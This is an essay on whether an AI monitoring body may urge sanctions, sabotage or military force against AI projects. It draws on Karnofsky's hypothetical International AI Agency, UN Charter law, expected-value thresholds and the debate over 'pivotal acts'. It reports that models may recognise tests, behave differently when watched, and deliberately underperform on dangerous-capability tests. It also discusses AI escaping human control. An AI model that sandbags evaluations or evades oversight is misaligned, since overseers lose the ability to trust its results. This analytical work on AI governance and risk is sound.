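# Whether an AI monitoring body may recommend coercive measures against rival AI development

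## What a monitoring body is and how a recommendation differs from an order

An AI monitoring body is an organisation that tracks AI projects and judges how dangerous they are. It may be a private non-profit, an office of one government, or a treaty-backed international agency; the idea of an International AI Agency covers all three. Under several proposals, if the body concluded that a project endangered everyone, it would also urge governments to stop the project against the owner's will, through trade bans, sanctions, sabotage or, in extreme cases, military force.

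Suppose the staff of a monitoring body have satellite pictures of a new data centre abroad, records of chip purchases, and an account from an engineer who quit. They conclude that the laboratory running the site will probably, within months, train an AI that could escape human control. The laboratory denies this and will not let them in. Should the staff tell governments only what they believe about the laboratory, or also recommend a response?

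The fear in this scene is of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, set out the case for this fear in Persuasion in June 2026. Developers train AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, so even they do not know how the systems work inside. They are also making the systems more autonomous. A system far more capable than people, with aims of its own, could overpower any country's security forces, whichever country had built it. If that is right, a laboratory's mistake could kill people who had no say in the project, and outsiders have some claim to intervene.

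Doubters reject different steps of this argument. Some think that no such system is near, or that it would not have aims of its own. Others expect alignment research, the effort to make AI do what people want, to keep pace. Miotti, who is an advocate, replies that capabilities are growing far faster than understanding, but this is disputed. The dispute directly affects a monitoring body's work. A nuclear inspector can measure enriched uranium, but a finding that an AI project could produce an escaped superintelligence is partly a forecast, because nobody has yet seen one.

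AI in late 2026 falls short of superintelligence, but governments already treat it as a security matter. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held its Mythos model back from wide release because it was so skilled at cyberattacks. According to Miotti, the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. The company had to disable them, and stronger models have followed since.

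### Four steps from suspicion to action

A finding is a judgment of fact, such as that a project could produce an AI that escapes control. A recommendation advises governments to take some measure but is not legally binding. An authorisation is a decision under a treaty or statute that makes an otherwise unlawful measure lawful. The final step is the act, in which a government or its agents carry out the measure. Each step can go wrong on its own. A sound finding can lead to a foolish recommendation, and governments sometimes act without any finding.

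An order differs from all of these because it obliges somebody to act. Under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter, when the Security Council finds a threat to the peace, it "shall make recommendations, or decide" on measures. Article 25 obliges member states to carry out the Council's decisions, but they have no such duty to follow its recommendations.

The UN Security Council's resolution 83 (1950), adopted two days after North Korea invaded the South, contains both a finding and a recommendation. The Council determined that the attack was a breach of the peace. It noted from the report of the United Nations Commission on Korea, a group of observers, that the North had neither stopped fighting nor withdrawn, and that "urgent military measures are required". It then recommended that members help the South repel the attack. On a natural reading, the sentence about the report attributes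 the call for military measures, as well as the facts, to the observers. The recommendation did not oblige any member to act, but ten days later the Council's resolution 84 (1950) welcomed the "prompt and vigorous support" that governments had already given.

The UN Security Council's resolution 678 (1990) "authorizes", rather than recommends, that the states working with Kuwait "use all necessary means" unless Iraq complied with earlier resolutions by 15 January 1991. It specifies who may act, for what purpose and after what date, and it requests regular reports. The 1950 recommendation on Korea has a purpose but no deadline and no duty to report. Any monitoring body could make a recommendation like the one on Korea, but it would need a treaty that gave it the power to issue an authorization like resolution 678.

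### Why advice that binds no one still matters

A recommendation can give a government that already wants to act a justification, and a reluctant government must explain why it is ignoring the experts. Advice can also make action less politically risky at home. Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, measured how far Americans rallied behind their president during militarised disputes between states from 1945 to 2001. Security Council support added as many as 9 points to presidential approval. Other United Nations actions and those of regional security organisations had no significant effect.

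One explanation is that the Council is hard to persuade. Its members disagree about so much that the public can learn something from their approval about the motives for a war and its likely costs. If this explanation is right, a monitoring body would have to be independent for its advice to influence anyone.

Chu (2025), in *Social Cues*, disputes this. He studied humanitarian wars using old polls, case histories, a survey of British parliamentarians, and survey experiments in the United States, Japan and Egypt. Among Americans and Japanese, endorsement by NATO raised support for war, even though NATO is not seen as neutral. The Security Council's approval added little once NATO had approved, but NATO's approval still added some support when the Council had already approved. Egyptians responded to neither and paid more attention to the Arab League. Chu concludes that people take their cue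 from institutions that represent their own group.

These results do not fully agree. Chapman and Reiter counted real disputes, which differ in many ways besides the Council's position. Chu's experiments isolate the effect of an endorsement better, but they concern wars to stop atrocities, and neither study tested endorsements by AI experts. Still, if Chu is even roughly right, a monitoring body need not be neutral to increase domestic support for force. It only has to belong to the right group of countries, though its endorsement may carry very little weight outside that group.

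The targeted laboratory learns of the recommendation too, and may respond by halting development or allowing inspections. It may also hide its chips, train faster, or persuade its government that an attack is coming and that the government should strike first.

### The range of coercive measures

A coercive measure stops or hinders a project against its owner's will. This covers a wide range of actions, but not public criticism alone.

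| Measure | Effect on an AI project | Position under the UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Export ban | Denies it chips, chip-making machines or access to models | Not armed force; states commonly act alone |
| Targeted sanctions | Freeze its owners' money or block their travel | Not armed force; the Security Council can make them binding |
| Full embargo | Cuts its country's trade, transport and communications | Not armed force; the Council can make it binding |
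| Cyber sabotage | Corrupts its training runs or wrecks its equipment | Disputed; heavy physical damage may count as force |
| Blockade, or seizure by troops | Stops its shipments or takes its hardware | Armed force |
| Military strike | Destroys its data centres or power supply | Armed force |

In 2004 a high-level panel that the UN Secretary-General had asked to rethink collective security described sanctions as a "necessary middle ground between war and words". The proposal in Persuasion names two of the milder coercive measures, export controls and sanctions, along with intelligence cooperation. These measures could hurt because the supply chain for advanced AI is narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines for making them, and Nvidia in the United States produces the great majority of the best designs.

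A body that recommends a mild measure should expect to be asked what happens if the measure fails. Under Article 42 of the UN Charter, the Security Council may use force if it considers that measures short of force "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". Because of the words "would be", the Council can use force without trying sanctions first.

### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another or threaten to. A public threat to bomb a laboratory unless it closes is therefore already a legal problem. The Charter has two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Under Chapter VII, the Council can also approve the use of force once it has determined that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or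 an act of aggression.

The Council has broad powers, but a decision of this kind needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Resolution 83 passed because the Soviet Union was absent and could not veto it. The leading AI developers are American and Chinese, so the Council is very unlikely to authorise force against the projects that would worry a monitoring body most.

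*Uniting for peace* (1950) allows the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to recommend collective measures when a veto blocks the Security Council. The Assembly may recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not for a threat. An unfinished AI project is at most a threat, so the Assembly could not recommend bombing one under the resolution. The resolution also created a commission of observers, who could enter a country only with its consent.

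Much then depends on how early a state may defend itself. Pre-emptive force responds to an attack that is about to happen, while preventive force responds to a danger that may arise later. Some lawyers draw finer distinctions. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter of an Oxford handbook on the use of force, uses "anticipatory" self-defence for a response to a missile about to leave its launcher and "pre-emptive" self-defence for a response to a slightly more distant attack. Wilmshurst (2005), in a statement of principles for the London institute Chatham House, reported that the right to avert an imminent attack is "widely, though not universally, accepted". Preventive self-defence has much weaker support. The United Nations panel accepted force against an imminent attack if nothing else would deflect it and the response was proportionate. It said every preventive case should go to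 the Security Council, because it feared the precedent: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all."

The laboratory in the opening scene fits badly into either category. The panel wanted evidence of capability and "specific intent", but nobody at the laboratory is planning an attack, and a company that might lose control of its own product has no hostile intent. If the case belongs in either category, it is preventive, which means that states need the Council's approval. The panel reassured impatient governments that when the Council declines to act against a distant threat, there is "by definition, time" for persuasion and deterrence. That holds for a reactor that will take years to produce a bomb, but less clearly for a training run that might go from harmless to uncontrollable without any stage that outsiders could see. Advocates of earlier action can fairly raise this objection. But the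 panel had already considered the argument that some harms are too great to wait for, in connection with nuclear terrorism, and still refused to let single states judge for themselves.

### Rival projects and dangerous ones

A rival project belongs to a competitor of the people who fund, staff or control the monitoring body, whereas a dangerous project is one that could do great harm, whoever owns it. A careful laboratory in a competing country is a rival but may be fairly safe, and the most reckless laboratory in the world may be in the body's own country.

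Fear of a rival's growth is an old motive for preventive war. Silverstone's essay on the subject cites Sparta's alarm at the rise of Athens. It also quotes Theodore Roosevelt, who said in 1897 that if he were an Englishman he would take the first chance to crush the German navy "and the German commercial marine". Roosevelt included the merchant ships even though they were commercial competitors rather than an invasion threat.

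Ordinary people make a related mistake. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) ran survey experiments in the United States and Britain and found much less support for striking a democracy than for striking an otherwise identical autocracy. Respondents saw the democracy as less threatening and an attack on it as less moral; their estimates of cost and success mattered less. In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024) reanalysed these data and attributed the gap to ethnocentrism and race. On either account, how dangerous people think an action is depends partly on who is doing it. Trained analysts may resist this bias better than poll respondents do, but these studies did not test that.

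A monitoring body can easily confuse rival AI developers with dangerous ones. Friendly laboratories let its staff in and answer questions, but it has to watch unfriendly ones by satellite, and it can easily mistake their secrecy for recklessness. The available tools also work mainly against rivals, since a ban on chip exports hurts only those outside the group that makes the chips. Some rivals are also dangerous. A laboratory racing to catch up may cut corners, and a hostile government with a very powerful and perfectly obedient AI would be a danger to its enemies.

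That last danger, however, comes from a rival's success. The argument for letting outsiders intervene on everyone's behalf is based on the danger of failure, in which nobody controls the AI and it harms its makers along with everyone else. If a body begins recommending intervention to prevent a rival's success, it has started to work for its sponsors. One check is whether it would give the same advice about a laboratory at home on the same evidence. Miotti's proposal passes as written, because it would have the United States ban superintelligence domestically too.

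### Two senses of legitimacy

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. A body that only recommends does not rule, so the right in question is the more modest right to be heeded.

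Even the modest right to recommend places a considerable demand on governments. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a legitimate institution gives others a reason to comply that does not depend on whether they like the particular rule. Similarly, a legitimate advisory body would give governments a reason to give its advice weight without redoing the whole assessment. This matters for AI because much of the evidence will be secret or highly technical, and few governments could check it. Buchanan and Keohane do not require an institution to be perfectly just, and they deny that the consent of states is enough to make one legitimate, partly because many states do not represent their own people. They do require what they call epistemic virtues, qualities that let outsiders challenge and correct an institution's aims.

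Neither sense of legitimacy is the same as legality. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without Security Council approval, and Chu recounts that much of the world called the intervention both illegal and legitimate. The United Nations panel wanted the use of force to be both legal and legitimate, and it offered the Council five tests for any use of force, including the seriousness of the threat and the balance of consequences. Moral tests for preventive force require more.

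The survey evidence on endorsements concerns only what people believe. It helps predict whether a recommendation will lead to action, but it cannot show whether the body deserved to be followed. A body with a loyal public could persuade several governments to carry out a strike even if its evidence were poor. Another might have excellent evidence and still fail to persuade the government of the country where the laboratory stands, which is the only one able to close it peacefully.

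## Karnofsky's 2022 proposal for an International AI Agency

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described a monitoring body that might call for force. He named it the International AI Agency (IAIA), after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It was part of a hypothetical scenario, set in a world much like today's, in which he worked out what the people involved should do. He did not draft a charter for the agency.

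In Karnofsky's scenario, a company called Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and the balance of power. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. If Magma goes ahead, its system may have aims that nobody intended and take control from humans, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma holds back, a less careful developer may cause the same disaster, which he calls inaction risk.

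The IAIA deals mostly with inaction risk. It could be a private nonprofit that monitors only companies that agree to it, or a treaty agency with legal powers. Either way, it tracks the major projects and presses the careless ones to improve. It can begin with private talks and public statements, or offer endorsements that help a company hire good staff and obtain computing power. If a company fails its audits, the agency can recommend penalties or closure, or order them if it is a regulator. Once Magma has a powerful and reliably aligned system, the company and the agency use it to find security holes, detect rogue AIs and check that developers are following the rules.

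Karnofsky hopes this will be enough, but he gives several reasons it might not be. Alignment methods that work at first could fail as systems grow. Dangerous AIs might do catastrophic damage even if safe ones had several times their resources. The careless developers might also pull ahead.

### Suppression "by any means necessary"

Karnofsky discusses drastic measures that could apply both before and after Magma has a safe system. They would apply if Magma or the IAIA believed that it was necessary to suppress the deployment of dangerous AI worldwide and that milder measures could not achieve this. The IAIA might then recommend that governments suppress AI development or deployment "by any means necessary, including via credible threat of military intervention, by cyberattack, etc." With enough legal authority, it might authorise or order the suppression instead. Magma could make the same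 appeal, though Karnofsky expects that governments would give it less attention.

He compares this to how governments have suppressed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The last comparison barely supports using force, since governments phased out those gases through treaty and trade restrictions.

Karnofsky also warns that the appeal could backfire. Whoever makes it should already know the governments well, because a clumsy approach could provoke the reaction "We'd better deploy the most advanced AI systems possible before our rivals do". This is a serious problem for the idea. If a government believes the IAIA, it has just learned that AI will soon be powerful enough to decide its fate and that a competitor may be months from having such AI. It could reasonably respond by helping to suppress the competitor's project,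 but it could also build faster.

Governments might use advanced AI to carry out the suppression, for example through better surveillance or new weapons. Karnofsky would want such systems to be very likely safe. But he can imagine circumstances in which Magma and the IAIA should advocate taking a real risk of deploying a catastrophically misaligned AI, even though the IAIA would have been set up to prevent such deployments. Magma's system might cause a global catastrophe, but other developers would be about to deploy systems that are even more likely to. He calls this a true last resort and wants a high bar for it, because people in that position will tend to think the world is better off if they act first.

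### Where the agency's power would come from

For most of his discussion, Karnofsky assumes that the IAIA's main tool is "informal legitimacy", meaning that it has attracted the best experts, its recommendations are well argued, and people commonly think governments should follow them by default. This corresponds to the right to be heeded, in both the normative and the sociological sense.

Karnofsky suggests that the US Congress could add to this power by authorising the executive branch in advance to act on the agency's formal recommendations. That would merge two of the four steps from suspicion to action. A government normally has to find its own legal basis for acting on a recommendation, but here the recommendation would complete the president's authority under American law. The president would still have to decide whether to act, but Congress would have voted before seeing any evidence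 about the project in question. Congress also cannot waive the UN Charter's ban on force, so a strike could be legal under American law and still violate international law.

Karnofsky wants the agency to be flexible rather than follow fixed rules of the form "if this verifiable event happens, take that action". This is sensible, because a rule written around today's AI could soon be obsolete. But a developer trying to stay out of trouble could not find out in advance what would count as dangerous, and its government could not easily tell an honest judgment from a convenient one.

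In 2022, Karnofsky thought that before anyone set up a regulator of this kind, researchers needed ways to monitor AI projects around the world and to tell how dangerous a system is.

### Assuming that both actors are good

Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the IAIA are both "good actors" and regard each other as such, meaning that they are actually doing what they can for humanity, not just intending to. He admits that this assumption is rosy and chose it to bring out as many useful strategies as possible. He adds that in reality Magma might have to be wary of the agency, or the agency might act as Magma's adversary.

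The passage on drastic measures describes what an agency should do if it is well-meaning and competent. That assumption is fair for exploring strategies, but it leaves out most of the question of legitimacy. Governments would have to decide whether to give the same power to an agency that might be mistaken or controlled by a particular party.

Even an honest IAIA would look biased to outsiders, and a foreign government could sensibly conclude that it was the enforcement arm of a rival project. Magma competes with the developers that the agency judges, and in Karnofsky's plan it also supplies much of the agency's evidence and many of its tools. The agency might require other developers to match Magma's best alignment methods, and Magma's most useful products might go only to countries that accept the agency's monitoring. If several powers later tried to dominate the world, Magma might help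 a "beneficial coalition" to do so first.

Secrecy would make the suspicion worse. Karnofsky wants Magma and the IAIA to share sensitive information with cautious developers and keep it from incautious ones, but he doesn't say who decides which developers are cautious. There is a real safety reason to withhold the information, since evidence of what a system can do may also help others build it. But Buchanan and Keohane want outsiders to be able to challenge an institution, and the developers with the strongest reason to challenge the agency, those it calls incautious, would have the least information for doing so.

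### How much suspicion is enough

Karnofsky would have the IAIA consider drastic measures once it "suspects" that a developer may be about to release an AI that causes a worldwide disaster. Considering a measure is less than recommending it, and in the fuller passage he writes of coming to believe that suppression is imperative. But he does not say how strong the suspicion or the belief must be. The following example uses invented figures to show how much depends on this.

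Suppose 2% of the projects the agency watches are dangerous, and it flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 projects, it flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones. A flagged project therefore has a 27% chance (18/67) of being dangerous. The agency raises nearly three false alarms for every true one because safe projects are so much more common.

Whether 27% is enough depends on what coercion would achieve and what it would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the project is dangerous, *s* the chance that coercion works, and *L* the loss averted if it does. Let *C* be the direct harm of the coercion, *e* the chance that it leads to war, and *W* the loss from that war. An agency that compares expected gains with expected losses should recommend coercion only if

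*p* × *s* × *L* > *C* + *e* × *W*

With *s* = 0.5, *L* = 100, *C* = 1 and *W* = 60, a 10% chance of war makes the right-hand side 7, so coercion is worthwhile if *p* is above 14%. The flagged project qualifies. It stops qualifying when the chance of war reaches about 21%. At 25%, the right-hand side is 16 and the threshold for *p* is 32%.

Nobody can estimate the chance of a war between major powers that precisely. The agency's experts would also be the wrong people to ask, because their expertise is in AI, and the answer depends on how a foreign government will react to being attacked. This is a reason for the agency to publish its estimate of *p* and leave the rest to the people who are accountable for decisions about war.

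The 2% is no more reliable, since there is no record of AI catastrophes to estimate it from. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot even list the possible catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities, and that people tend to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that analysts systematically write and refine catastrophic scenarios as part of the estimate.

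Careful estimates of the risk in Karnofsky's scenario differ widely. In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, two forecasters estimated the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI, one at 25% and the other at 56%. If the danger comes from Magma's own system, Magma's *p* is 75% or 44%, both above the 32% threshold. By this test, the IAIA should also recommend coercion against Magma, the careful company. The IAIA seems unlikely to do so because it depends on Magma for its tools.

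### What happens when the loss is nearly infinite

The example sets the loss from an AI catastrophe at less than twice the loss from a war. Many people who worry about AI would call this far too low, because human extinction would also destroy everything future generations might have had. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a later plan for Magma, treats the dangers as plausible enough to "dominate most common sense ways to perform cost-benefit analysis". The plan is for a company rather than a monitoring body, but the other terms in the formula would hardly matter to an agency that reasoned this way.

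In the example, a project that the agency clears still has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, because the agency misses one dangerous project in ten. The table shows what happens to flagged and cleared projects as *L* grows and *s*, *C* and *W* stay the same.

| Loss averted (*L*) | Chance of war (*e*) | Threshold for *p* | Flagged project (27%) | Cleared project (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14% | Coerce | Leave alone |
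| 100 | 25% | 32% | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 1,000 | 25% | 3.2% | Coerce | Leave alone |
| 1,000 | 100% | 12% | Coerce | Leave alone |
| 100,000 | 25% | 0.03% | Coerce | Coerce |

At *L* = 1,000, the agency should recommend coercion against a flagged project even if war is certain. At *L* = 100,000, it should recommend coercion even against projects that have passed its test. If *L* is large enough, the agency needs no evidence to recommend coercion, and a government that wanted to attack a competitor could use the same argument.

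Even if the loss is as large as an advocate of coercion might claim, the calculation has to include every way coercion could cause the same loss. A war could destroy civilisation, in which case *W* is enormous too. If the recommendation sets off the race that Karnofsky warns about, it also makes a catastrophe from other projects more likely. Coercion against the flagged project lowers the chance of catastrophe by *p* × *s*, or about 13 percentage points. If it raises the chance from other projects by more than that, it does harm on balance, however large *L* is. A huge *L* therefore gives the agency a strong reason to care about which action lowers the total risk, but it is not evidence that force would do so.

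### What outside evaluators can establish today

In the example, the agency also has a test that catches 90% of dangerous projects. Outside evaluators have no comparable test for misalignment, in which an AI has aims that its makers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, resembles the weakest version of the IAIA because it assesses AI companies with their permission. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it studied the risk that AI agents inside a company could go rogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. All four are American, so the study provided no information about the foreign laboratories that an American government would be most tempted to coerce.

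In October 2026 METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

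Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They expect better terms in future. Some of the difficulty would remain even with full access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that the company also worries about testing, because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, and could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills.

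More access does help. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR decided that Anthropic had not adequately supported this. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive internal data on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could not settle whether they had, even with the company's cooperation.

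Outsiders also have to take some of this on trust. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that the details could help others go faster. A monitoring body that wanted governments to act on its advice would face the same trade-off, with far more at stake if its hidden evidence were wrong.

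Karnofsky has seen this problem from the company's side. He and three others wrote the main report in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from misaligned models. METR also reviewed the report.

An agency should not treat a failure to rule out danger as a finding of danger. If METR cannot confidently rule out misalignment at a company that answers its questions, no agency could rule it out at a laboratory it watches by satellite. An agency that flagged every project it could not clear would flag nearly all of them. In the worked example, a flagged project would then have a 2% chance of being dangerous, the same as the agency's initial estimate. The agency could still have good reason to ask for access or better safeguards, since these are useful under uncertainty and do little harm if the suspicion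 is wrong.

### Belfield's case for an agreement before deployment

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, considered the same situation from a worried competitor's point of view. He imagined a state with highly convincing evidence that a rival could probably deploy advanced AI within two years. The state could acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment, or threaten coercion.

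Belfield thinks a major power is unlikely to acquiesce, though it has happened. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union later accepted its own dissolution without a major war. Coercion is attractive because a state can start it alone. But Belfield expects sanctions and sabotage to delay a determined rival more often than they stop it, and each failure encourages a harsher measure. The value of *s* in the formula may therefore be well below 0.5, since a project that resumes after a year is still dangerous. He also points out that sanctions are mainly a tool of the United States and its allies, who control the leading currency and most of the cloud computing market.

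Under his preferred agreement, the parties would deploy no advanced AI until they could prove that it was aligned, and they would settle in advance what it could be used for. The agreement on uses is for governments that fear a rival's success in aligning AI as well as its failure. Everyone would probably accept medical research and clean energy, but not military research. Belfield notes that even using AI to prevent global catastrophes could be controversial, because it may involve surveillance and interference in other countries.

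To check compliance, states could notify each other of large training runs, inspect data centres, interview scientists and protect whistleblowers. They might also build controls that require permission from two countries before certain computers can run. Belfield is unsure whether any of this would reassure them enough. He calls an agreement perhaps the "least-bad option" and thinks a good solution might combine it with some deterrence.

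An agreement may come too late, because Karnofsky's drastic measures are for the case in which there is no time left to negotiate, and arms control treaties often take years. It would also need some way to deal with cheating, which may again mean coercion. But a monitoring body would be in a much better position under an agreement. It could report that a country had started a forbidden training run, which others could check, whereas the IAIA would have to forecast what an AI will do. The country's government would have accepted the rule beforehand, so it would have less excuse to treat enforcement as an attack. An agreement could therefore make both false alarms and war less likely.

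Belfield assumes that states know how far their rivals have progressed, but concedes that they often have not known this. American intelligence overestimated the German bomb project and, in the late 1950s, the number of Soviet missiles. Western governments also missed a huge Soviet biological weapons programme. An agency that recommends coercion would depend on the same kind of knowledge, but would have no inspectors to correct its mistakes.

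### Critch's case against planning to shut others down

The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized a bolder idea than Karnofsky's. Some people in the AI safety community held that the first company to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of what people can, should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. They called this a pivotal act. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) accepts their premises that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first company must therefore attack the rest.

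He argues that the company does not have to do everything itself. Long before it has AGI, it will develop surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to neutral and influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those people can then help bring about regulation.

Critch also thinks the plan does harm before anyone carries it out. Staff who leave will tell other companies that the firm is prepared to destroy their hardware. Those companies will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and will race harder and take more risks. The firm will have trouble cooperating with anybody, and if it ever gets a powerful weapon, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a follow-up from June 2022, he adds that the firm would have to hire people willing to violate property laws and state borders. Its chief executive would then have to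 worry that one of them might steal the AI and use it for what they see as the greater good.

Critch thinks that humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is building one unsafely, but he objects to AGI companies planning to do it. His argument therefore supports the IAIA insofar as it is a separate monitoring body that advises governments. He would object if Magma lobbied for cyberattacks on its competitors or supplied the AI to carry them out. The fear he describes would also extend to the IAIA if competitors saw it as Magma's partner, and a standing power to recommend sabotage could frighten them even if the agency never used it.

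Several readers thought Critch was too hopeful about outsiders. One commented that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", and said that supporters of pivotal acts were much more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, rather than mistaken in their logic. Eliezer Yudkowsky had used "burn all GPUs" (the chips that train AI) as his example of a pivotal act. In a reply to Critch's follow-up, he wrote that he chose the phrase to be frank about how frightening such acts are. He argued that proposals that leave the process vague sound less frightening, but nobody can tell whether they are until someone fills in the details. This is also a fair challenge to Karnofsky's "by any means necessary", which doesn't specify who would attack whom or what would happen afterward.

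Another reader doubted a premise that Critch had granted, arguing that a safe leading AI might not have to shut anyone down. It might instead protect people from the other AIs by developing vaccines, deterring attacks or helping rivals compromise. Karnofsky hopes Magma's safe systems will do much the same, and considers force only if they fail.

The dispute about outsiders is partly factual, and later events have somewhat strengthened Critch's position. About a year after the essay appeared, a critic commented on its LessWrong copy that the world had moved "marginally closer" to governments stopping work on AI capabilities, and that their own earlier comment deserved less credit. The American export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026 went further, but restricted the use of AI rather than its development.

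## A proposal to hold states to account for preventive force

Karnofsky did not draft a charter for his agency, so he did not have to settle what it would owe a country that governments attacked on its mistaken advice. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane had already worked on a version of this problem in which states, rather than an agency, call for the attack. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), published the year after the American-led invasion of Iraq, they argue that preventive force can be justified, but only if the states that urge it have to answer afterwards for what they claimed. More unusually, they would also hold the states that oppose it to account.

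### The positions they reject

Buchanan and Keohane call their view cosmopolitan, meaning that everyone's basic rights count, wherever they live, though a state may give its own citizens some priority. They assume that force is sometimes permissible to stop ongoing, massive violations of those rights. If so, it seems arbitrary to rule out force against equally grave violations that someone is preparing. They point to the criminal law of conspiracy, under which people who plan a murder together can be guilty before anyone gets hurt.

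The traditional theory of just war, as they read it, forbids all preventive force. They object that waiting can make a threat harder to avert, as it did for Britain and France, which had better grounds for fearing Germany in 1939 than in 1936. They also criticize the existing legal rule, which leaves the decision to the Security Council, because a permanent member can veto a well-founded case for selfish reasons without penalty.

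Two other views are too permissive by the proposal's standards. The first, the national interest view, holds that leaders should do whatever serves their own nation, which ignores the rights of the foreigners they would bomb. The second is the expanded right of self-defence in the 2002 US National Security Strategy, which covered attacks of uncertain time and place and left the government to judge its own case. Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, had a similar worry in *The Rules on Preventive Force*. He was not a cosmopolitan, but he expected chaos if every nation defined such rights for itself, and he wanted agreed principles and a mechanism for applying them.

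### What a state would have to do

Under the scheme, a state that wanted to use preventive force would go through these steps:

1. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and signs a contract with a diverse group of states.
2. In the contract, it agrees to let an impartial body evaluate the action afterwards.
3. If the Council blocks the action, the state may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which holds its own hearing and its own later review.
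4. After the action, the impartial body examines whether each side's earlier statements were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
5. Depending on the findings, penalties fall on the states that intervened or on those that opposed them.

The reviewers would have to consider both whether the state's claims were true and whether it was reasonable to believe them, since a government could have good grounds for a claim that proved false. Buchanan and Keohane thought that, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, the United States had arguably failed both tests. Article 51 of the UN Charter already requires a state that defends itself to report to the Council, but the state writes its own report, and the article sets no criteria for it and no penalty for a bad one.

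An intervener that lost the review would owe compensation. If it had occupied the country, it would still have to feed people and keep order, but it would lose much of its power to make decisions there. A strong state might promise to pay and then refuse, so the paper suggests that it put assets in escrow beforehand. The United States and Iran used such an arrangement in the 1981 agreements that ended the hostage crisis. The paper compares opponents of a justified action to conscientious objectors, who may refuse to fight but must accept an equivalent burden, and this gives some idea of what those opponents might owe.

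An intervener with a Security Council veto could try to block the review. To prevent this, the Council would agree in advance to treat votes on the review body, its report and any penalties as procedural. Procedural decisions need only nine votes, and no state can veto them.

Powerful states would have some reasons to sign. Other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, whereas the United States was paying more than 80% of the cost of the 2003 invasion, which the Council had not approved. Accepting a review also makes a government more believable, much as a used-car seller gains trust by letting the buyer bring a mechanic. Banta (2018) ranks the scheme among the most sophisticated proposals for preventive war on cosmopolitan grounds.

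The democratic coalition is the proposal's weakest part. It would bypass the Security Council veto, which the political scientist Inis Claude compared to a fuse in an electrical circuit. He thought it safer for the Council to be unable to act when great powers are in sharp conflict. China and Russia would probably see such a coalition as a hostile alliance, and elected leaders answer to their own voters, not to the people they bomb. Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became sceptical of such coalitions.

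### Standards for the decision and for the institution

The UN's high-level panel reported in the same year. In the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), it set out five criteria that the Security Council should always consider before it approves force:

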